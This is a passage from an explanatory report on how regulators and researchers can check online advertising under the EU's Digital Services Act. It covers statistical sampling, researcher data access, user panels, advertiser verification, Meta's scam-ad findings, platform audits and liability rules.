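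The platform must also be unable to predict which entries the regulator will sample. The platform could first send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The regulator would then choose entries at random. If the regulator announced its choices before the platform had fixed the list, the platform could clean up only those entries, as Meta did with the searches it expected Japanese regulators to run.

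A sample of ads can also misrepresent what people saw. Suppose ten of the runway campaign's 400 ads appeared 80,000 times each, while the other 390 shared the remaining 100,000 appearances. If 200 of those small ads contain a false claim, the claim is in half of the campaign's ads but only about 6% of its appearances. The regulator can estimate the second figure by picking appearances at random from the 900,000 and reading the ad shown in each. An ad's chance of selection is then proportional to how often it appeared.

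View weighting also stops advertisers from diluting the result. The airport could upload 10,000 harmless variants that almost nobody sees and cut the share of its ads with the false claim from 50% to 2%, but the share of views that included the claim would barely change. However, a lie told only to the residents of one street would barely affect the result, so a regulator worried about such ads would have to draw a separate sample of ads with small audiences.

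A keyword search in an ad library meets none of these conditions. It returns only ads that the platform has recorded and that match the word, and a platform can guess which words investigators will try. Each ad counts as one result whether ten people or a million saw it, and Google and TikTok publish reach too vaguely for anyone to correct for this. A reporter who searches for "runway" can prove that misleading ads exist but cannot estimate how common they are.

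### Asking platforms for data

Only a platform's own records could cover every appearance of every ad. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), they can also request private data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, gives recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. A log of ad appearances would presumably count as private data too.

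The private route opened in late October 2025, when detailed EU rules took effect, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported. National regulators decide who gets access, and most requests end up with Ireland's media regulator because most of the largest platforms have their EU base there. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, that regulator's guide, lists seven conditions. Applicants must

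- belong to a research organization
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- show that they can keep the data secure
- request only the data and time periods they need
- study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them
- publish their results free of charge.

A newspaper reporter would therefore not qualify. The public route is more open, since the Commission's decision against X established that a platform can't refuse researchers just because they aren't affiliated with an institution, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

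Regulators had received 49 applications for access to private data by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) cites a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who reported that regulators had approved none by mid-September, almost a year after researchers could first apply.

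*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a research team's unsuccessful application for TikTok data. The team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied on the day the online portal opened. They wanted data on paid political content, including posts that TikTok's research tools failed to return, content that users had reported, and internal moderation guidelines. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator refused because they had failed five of the seven conditions. For example, they had not proved that they worked for universities, because their documents were not in English or Irish.

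Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Applying this way takes a lot of staff time, which probably favors large universities. Successful applicants may also be unable to share the data with other scientists, who then can't check the results.

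Requests for public data succeed more often. Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project that tracks these requests, had recorded 46 applications by summer 2026, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report their results voluntarily, and the project's coordinator believes the true rejection rate is higher. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) also faulted TikTok and Meta for giving researchers inadequate access to public data.

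Even approved researchers can receive an incomplete set of posts. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran test accounts on Instagram before the 2024 US election and on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved over 4,000 recommended posts and looked for each one through the platforms' official research tools. Meta's tool left out accounts with too few followers, and that rule alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

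These percentages come from accounts set up to watch political content, and both companies have since changed which posts they count as public. But the percentages show how much a platform can shrink the sampling frame by defining "public" narrowly. The tools also left out much of the information about each post. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a viewer's browser. The missing information included AI labels, so researchers could not use the tools to estimate how many posts the platforms labeled.

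Limits on quantity matter less for sampling. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, which is too few to collect all the comments on a handful of viral posts. But a researcher who needed one query per item could collect a sample of 2,400 in three weeks. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes a research environment for people outside universities that allows analysis of up to 100,000 items, more than enough for most samples. TikTok can monitor all the work done there, which is a worse problem than the limit because the company could learn what researchers are looking for.

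### Panels of users

Researchers can get data without asking the platform by recruiting people to share what they see. In the Australian Ad Observatory, users donate ads from their feeds. Angus and colleagues, who work on the project, have studied political ads, alcohol marketing and advertisers' environmental claims. Panels can record ads that are missing from a platform's ad library, as the German panel of Who Targets Me users did.

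Panels could also measure ads that only one person sees. If 2,000 randomly chosen people donated copies of the offers they received, researchers could estimate how many such offers were misleading, even if no two were the same.

The number of ads in a panel exaggerates how much it can reveal, because one person's ads tend to be alike. The French panel in the case against X recorded 31,362 ads from only 151 users, or about 208 each. Let *k* be the number of ads per person and *ρ* their similarity, from 0 (no more alike than ads from different people) to 1 (identical in the respect that matters). A panel with *n* ads is then worth about

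*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

ads drawn independently. If *ρ* were 0.05, the French ads would be worth about 2,800. Collecting for longer would barely help, since 151 people could never supply the equivalent of more than about 3,000 ads. Recruiting more people would help much more.

Small panels also miss local campaigns. Suppose the platform has 20 million users in the country and the runway ads reached 60,000 of them. A random panel of 151 users would have a 64% chance of including nobody who saw the ads, while a panel of 2,000 would include about six people who saw them. Paying 2,000 people €5 a month would cost €120,000 a year, and the researchers would also have to build and maintain the software. A browser extension is the simplest to build, but it misses ads in phone apps.

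Volunteers differ from other users, but researchers can correct for some of the differences. Suppose people over fifty are 40% of a platform's users but only 10% of the volunteers, and that 3% of the ads they see are scams, compared with 1% for everyone else. The unadjusted rate among volunteers would be 1.2%, although the true rate is 1.8%. Researchers can recover the true rate by giving the older volunteers more weight, provided those volunteers see the same ads as other people their age. That is doubtful, because people who install software to study ads may be warier than others and click on fewer scams, so the platform may show them fewer. Researchers can't correct for that difference without knowing how large it is.

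### Test accounts

Test accounts are better for finding out why a platform shows someone an ad. The DSA bans platforms from targeting ads at minors by profiling them. To test TikTok's compliance, *The DSA's Blind Spot* used three pairs of accounts, each with a supposed minor and a supposed adult who shared the same interests, gender and location. Over ten days the six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which the researchers' software classified 1,346 as advertising.

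The minors' accounts received few of the ads that TikTok sells, and those showed no sign of profiling. But the DSA's definition of an ad covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote, so it excludes videos that brands pay influencers to make. These videos matched the minors' interests closely, with profiling five to eight times as strong as in the ads TikTok sold for adults. Because the two accounts in each pair differed only in stated age, the researchers could attribute differences between them to age more confidently than with a panel of real people.

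The study cannot show how many misleading ads real teenagers see. Its videos came from the accounts of six invented users, who followed a script and lacked the friends, habits and years of viewing history that real teenagers have. Six accounts are also a small sample, however many videos each one watches.

Test accounts are quick to set up and need no volunteers, though Bekavac and Mayer's accounts required more than 200 hours of automated swiping. A bigger problem is that a platform may detect and block the accounts, or sue the researchers for breaking its terms. X has promised to state that its terms do not forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that this does not give researchers permission, and X could still block their software.

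### Privacy and the platform's list

Platforms object that researchers might mishandle sensitive data. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold similar access for $5,000 a month, so the data can't be too sensitive for vetted researchers. That shows that X is inconsistent, but not that either kind of access is safe. A better answer is that sampling needs very little personal data. To estimate how many ads are misleading, a regulator needs to see 2,400 ads, but not to know who saw them. If an ad's text identifies its viewer, the regulator's staff could read it on a secure computer and take away only their verdict. Test accounts avoid most of the problem because they don't belong to real people, and panels can ask their members for consent and save only the ads.

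Checking that the platform's list is complete is harder. Auditors, the European Commission, national regulators and vetted researchers can demand the data needed to check it (Liebe and Wiewiorra, 2023, *Data availability and data volume under the Digital Services Act*). Auditors have a right to all relevant data and can enter a platform's premises, but the platform pays them. Bekavac and Palmieri write that auditors have mostly checked procedures, and that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round. Vetted researchers are more independent, but none had access by mid-September 2026.

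The Commission and national regulators can demand data without going through the vetting procedure. They could check a platform's list of ads against its billing records, since the platform has good reason to record every ad it charges for. This wouldn't work for ordinary posts, which nobody pays the platform to show.

Regulators could also check the list against ads that people have seen. Suppose a panel of users donates 400 ads and the regulator finds 380 of them on the platform's list. If the panel is representative, the list covers about 95% of ads, give or take two percentage points. The panel's members would have to stay anonymous, because otherwise the platform could take special care to list the ads they saw.

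The regulator would also have copies of the 20 missing ads and could read them. If four broke the rule, the rate among missing ads would be about 20%. Combined with the 2% rate among listed ads, that gives an overall rate of 2.9%. Twenty ads are too few for a precise estimate, but the overall rate would probably be between 2.2% and 4.1%, a much narrower range than the 1.9% to 6.9% that the list alone allows.

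## Disclosure about advertisers and systems instead of single items

Generative AI makes new ads almost free, but a new company still needs a director, an address and a bank account. The rival airport in the runway vote can turn one ad into 2,000 overnight, but it is still one sponsor. Indicator and the American Sunlight Project counted 4,215 nudifier ads, which promoted only 15 services. Lawmakers can therefore limit the amount of disclosure there is to read by requiring it for advertisers, or for the systems that make and distribute ads, instead of for each ad.

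If 1,000 advertisers each go from 20 ad variants to 2,000, a team of five reviewers has a hundred times as many ads to check but the same number of advertisers. The team works about 830 hours a month, so it can spend about 50 minutes a month on each advertiser in either case. The drawback of checking advertisers instead of individual ads is that a sponsor can give its real name and still run a false ad.

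### Checking who the advertiser is

In 2025, most people who wanted to advertise on Meta's platforms needed only a user account, which required an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. An advertiser Meta had banned could open another account. Verification adds an identity check, and Meta has required a valid identity document and a confirmed US address for American political ads since 2018.

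Hyde-Carter (2025), in *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*, describes a broader version. Advertisers who meet Meta's risk criteria must verify and then name who pays for their ads and who benefits from them, and Meta shows both names under "Ad info". This check should prevent entries such as "ddd" in the payer field.

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify every advertiser, and in 2025 it said it had verified over 90% of them. Meta (2026) aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. The rest is supposed to come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop.

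Verified advertisers' share of revenue can be much higher than their share of all advertisers, because a few large companies spend so much. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) quotes Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, who put the verified share of advertisers at 50% in November, though that figure may cover only the region. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, almost all of it from ads, so the unverified tenth is about $20 billion. Meta internally projected $16 billion in 2024 from ads for scams and banned goods, an estimate it later called too inclusive. All of those ads could fall within the unverified tenth unless Meta is good at judging which advertisers are low-risk.

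### Evidence from Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan and Singapore require platforms to verify advertisers. Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads there by as much as 29%, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished. Taiwan's government reports that investment scams fell 96% and impersonation scams 94% over about a year. But it had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a complaints portal and set up partnerships to detect scams, so Meta's figure is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone.

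Meta's staff also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that compares totals, a third of the problematic advertising came from advertisers whose details Meta already had.

Some of the harm moved abroad because when Meta's software could not show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it showed them more often in other countries. If Taiwan loses 1,000 views of a scam ad and 600 of them reappear elsewhere, the worldwide total falls by only 400. Meta's staff concluded that scammers would keep shifting their ads unless verification applied worldwide.

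Taiwan got Meta to verify advertisers by threatening to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

### What verification costs

A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. That price does not rise with the number of ads, so for an advertiser with 2,000 variants it comes to one cent per ad. The larger cost to Meta would be lost business, which it feared could be 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion for 2024. That is close to the $7 billion a year it was earning from ads it considered high-risk scams, though the two estimates may not cover the same advertisers.

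For small advertisers, even $20 can matter. If Meta passed on the cost, a residents' group with $50 to spend on one ad would lose 40% of its budget, while the rival airport would hardly notice. Publishing advertisers' names can also discourage lawful speech. A tenant might not dare to run an ad about a landlord's broken heating if the landlord could look up who paid for it. A platform could reduce this problem by checking everyone's identity but publishing only the names of companies and political sponsors, and giving other names to authorities on a lawful request.

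### Front companies and rented accounts

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects articles that show how fraudsters get around identity checks. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies. These agencies share their accounts with smaller ones, whose clients never deal with Meta. Horwitz told several of the smaller agencies that his ads would break Meta's rules, and they still set up accounts for $30 or less, payable in cryptocurrency. The ads promised a return of 10% a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's system did not offer Taiwan or Singapore as places to show the ads, which suggests that verification laws there had blocked this method.

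Even verifying an agency does little if the agency hides its client. In 2024, newly verified Chinese resellers brought Meta advertising worth $240 million a year, and half of it broke Meta's safety rules.

A real company can also be a front. Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, though more than half its ads broke the rules against deception. Reuters went to look for its headquarters and found that the address did not exist. A consultancy hired by Meta reported that fraudsters also use AI to generate fake identity documents. The number of advertiser identities therefore grows slowly only if the platform checks them against something a fraudster cannot generate, such as a company register, a bank or a visit to the office.

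The platform must also be willing to ban the people it identifies. According to Meta's documents, a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders could collect more than 500.

### The Commission's findings against Meta

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI-made content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment.

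Most of the Commission's criticisms concern Meta's systems. It found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the scams were, had not given users adequate tools to report them, and had failed to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in large numbers, often automatically. Its suggested remedies include advertiser verification, better training for human reviewers, and sharing warnings with banks. Even if a regulator had every individual scam ad removed, the fake accounts could still post more.

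ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta said it already uses verification and had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. As with the DSA Transparency Database, these counts do not show what share of the total Meta caught.

Meta can still reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine under the DSA would exceed $12 billion. In internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, much less than a year's revenue from high-risk scam ads.

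### Risk reports and outside audits

The Commission also found that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Reports on a whole system let a regulator compare years like this and ask why so little has changed. But the Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings in December 2026, so the reports did not lead to quick action.

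The DSA's yearly outside audits are supposed to check whether a platform's account of its systems is true. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which total about 180 pages. EY audited the first three services, and KPMG audited TikTok. The two accounting firms had to answer the same legal questions but used very different evidence.

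| Question | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can users control their recommendations? | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to find | KPMG could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Does the platform know which users are minors? | EY reported "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures | EY accepted the ages that users had stated | KPMG gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because of an ongoing EU case |
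| Does it prevent ad targeting based on sensitive data? | EY found that advertisers could not select such data | EY relied on contracts that make others responsible for the data | KPMG tested whether software blocked forbidden keywords |

The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, though the two services differ in their users and how people use them. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other services received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and if this pattern continues, they will have reason to prefer auditors who express less doubt.

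Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential ones may contain better tests. But the public versions give outsiders little reason for confidence. For example, checking for forbidden keywords cannot reveal whether software has learned to target people with an illness based on the videos they watch.

A platform's own explanations can also mislead an auditor. An earlier study, cited by Solarova and colleagues, used TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only whether every video had an explanation would have missed the error.

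As a remedy, they propose running test accounts for weeks and comparing, say, the ads that teenagers and adults receive. But under the test in their example, a platform is judged to profile minors unless they see significantly fewer personalized ads than adults. A test with few accounts often fails to detect a real difference, so a platform that had reduced profiling could fail just because the test was small.

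### Why summaries need records underneath

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studies the audits of 19 services and argues that a duty to publish reports is not enough without an effective way to verify them. Bank auditors can examine how a bank monitors suspicious activity without reviewing every transaction. But they use standards that accountants have developed over decades, while platforms have used inconsistent formats and measures.

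Suppose a platform's software removes 950 scam ads and users report another 50 that it missed. The platform then reports that its software catches 95% of scam ads. If another 9,000 ran unnoticed, the true figure is 9.5%. Finding this error would require checking a random sample of the ads, because the report includes only the scams that the software or users caught.

Reports on systems cannot replace records of single ads, because without those records a platform that reports on itself has even more control over what outsiders learn than one that keeps a poor ad library. If auditors and researchers can check the main figures in a report against a sample of the records, they do not need to read every record.

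### Limits on volume

A platform or a lawmaker could also limit the number of items directly. If each of the 1,000 advertisers could run at most 20 variants a month, the team of five could read every ad again.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, introduced a limit of this kind on October 1, 2026. Each submitter may now post two papers a month. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, presented the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In October they rose to 42,152, a record at the time, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

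One month is too little to judge whether the cap failed, even though submissions rose. October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Doubling in two years takes growth of about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed the increase slightly, or October may have been an ordinary fluctuation. The totals also don't show whether the papers became better or worse.

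October shows that a limit per person does not limit the total. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper each and 1,000 people submit ten each, 40,000 in total. The cap cuts this to 32,000, unless the 1,000 prolific submitters ask their co-authors to submit the other 8,000. If AI also helps people who wrote one paper a year write one a month, the total can grow twelvefold without any of them reaching the limit. The cap also delays a researcher who has three good papers.

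A cap on ad variants would have similar gaps. It would work only if sponsors' identities were verified, since a sponsor with ten accounts would otherwise get ten allowances. It would also restrict some harmless speech. For example, a limit of 20 would prevent a charity from running one ad in all 24 official EU languages. The platform could count only versions that differ in substance, but it would then have to decide which differences matter, and software that groups near-duplicates already does this unreliably.

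### When platforms stop carrying the ads

A disclosure law can also reduce volume by making platforms leave the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both blamed the EU's new political advertising rules. Google objected that it lacked dependable data on local elections across the 27 countries, and that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably at scale. Meta called the requirements unworkable and complained of legal uncertainty.

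Political ads are difficult to identify, as Facebook's low recall in 2020 and 2021 showed, though the companies also had an interest in blaming the law. Large fines make such mistakes risky for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Suppose a platform with $200 billion in turnover earns $50 million a year in profit from European political ads. If the maximum fine is 6% of turnover, as under the DSA, even a 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $120 million, and the platform is better off stopping those ads. A small platform with the same political business but a turnover of $500 million would face an expected cost of only $300,000.

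The withdrawal probably removed openly political ads more effectively than disguised ones. A sponsor who declares an ad as political can no longer run it on Meta, but one who presents it as a plea for peace and quiet may still be able to, as repeat offenders did during Facebook's temporary ban in the United States. In the EU, an undeclared ad that Meta fails to catch goes into the general ad library, where its entry does not have to state a price and can disappear after one year instead of seven. The transparency law can therefore leave the public with less information about the political ads that remain.

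Losing these ads also hurts some speakers more than others. Established parties have followers, press coverage and money for posters, whereas a new residents' group may have relied on cheap ads to reach its neighbors. It can still post for free, but its posts mostly reach people who already follow it. Meta's withdrawal also covers ads on social issues, so it affects charities that have no candidate to support. People who dislike targeted political ads may still find these losses acceptable, and the law itself did not forbid the ads.

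### Rules on conduct

Critics of mandated disclosure would rather regulate conduct, for example by making platforms pay for their users' losses from scam ads. Platforms would still have to keep records so that someone could find the scams and prove where the losses came from, but those records would serve as evidence in a dispute.

Such a rule would change how readily platforms ban advertisers. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *g* the profit the platform loses by banning an honest one, and *L* its loss from keeping a fraudster. A platform that cares only about money bans the advertiser if

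*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

The Pulitzer Prizes' collection reports that Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged suspects below that threshold higher prices. A 95% threshold makes financial sense if keeping a fraudster costs the platform only a nineteenth as much as losing an honest customer. If liability made keeping a fraudster cost nine times as much as losing an honest customer, the threshold would fall to 10%. Many more fraudsters would then lose their accounts, but so would honest businesses, because nine in ten advertisers at the threshold would be honest. New, small businesses would probably suffer most, since they have no record to show that they are honest. Meta estimated that liability for scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, so its threshold would probably change a good deal.

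Penalties could also fall on advertisers. Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Auctions*, propose random audits of the auctions in which platforms sell ad space. In their model, an advertiser gains

*vx* − *price* − *r*(*e*),

where *v* is the value of the ad space to the advertiser, *x* is 1 if the advertiser wins and 0 otherwise, *e* is the ad's effect on other people, and *r*(*e*) is the expected penalty for harm. If an ad does €300 of harm and the auditor checks one advertiser in a hundred, a penalty of €30,000 for those it checks gives an expected penalty of €300. Advertisers who expect to gain less than that stay out of the auction. The auditor does not have to read most of the ads.

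In simulations based on posts and user-written corrections from X, Parker and colleagues estimate that such audits would bring benefits worth $1 million to $10 million a month for political ads on one large platform. They call the estimate illustrative, and no platform has tried the system. The system has two serious problems. A front company with €1,000 in the bank cannot pay a €30,000 penalty, so its expected penalty is €10 instead of €300. Requiring a €30,000 deposit would solve that but exclude the residents' group.

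The auditor also has to estimate harm in money. That is feasible for a scam with identifiable losses, but the paper's examples of harm include political ads that increase polarization. Penalties for provable fraud are much safer than penalties for harm in general. An authority that could fine a campaign for polarizing voters would have a dangerous power over its opponents, and a small group could not risk a €30,000 penalty even if it believed its ad was fair.

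AI tools make it less clear who should be responsible for an ad. Since October 30, 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for its AI edits to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). When Horwitz placed the test ads, Meta's software suggested ten variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", and prompted Horwitz to approve them all at once. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken of testing some 4,000 versions of an ad. A shop owner who spent two and a half minutes reading each version would need about 167 hours to read them all.
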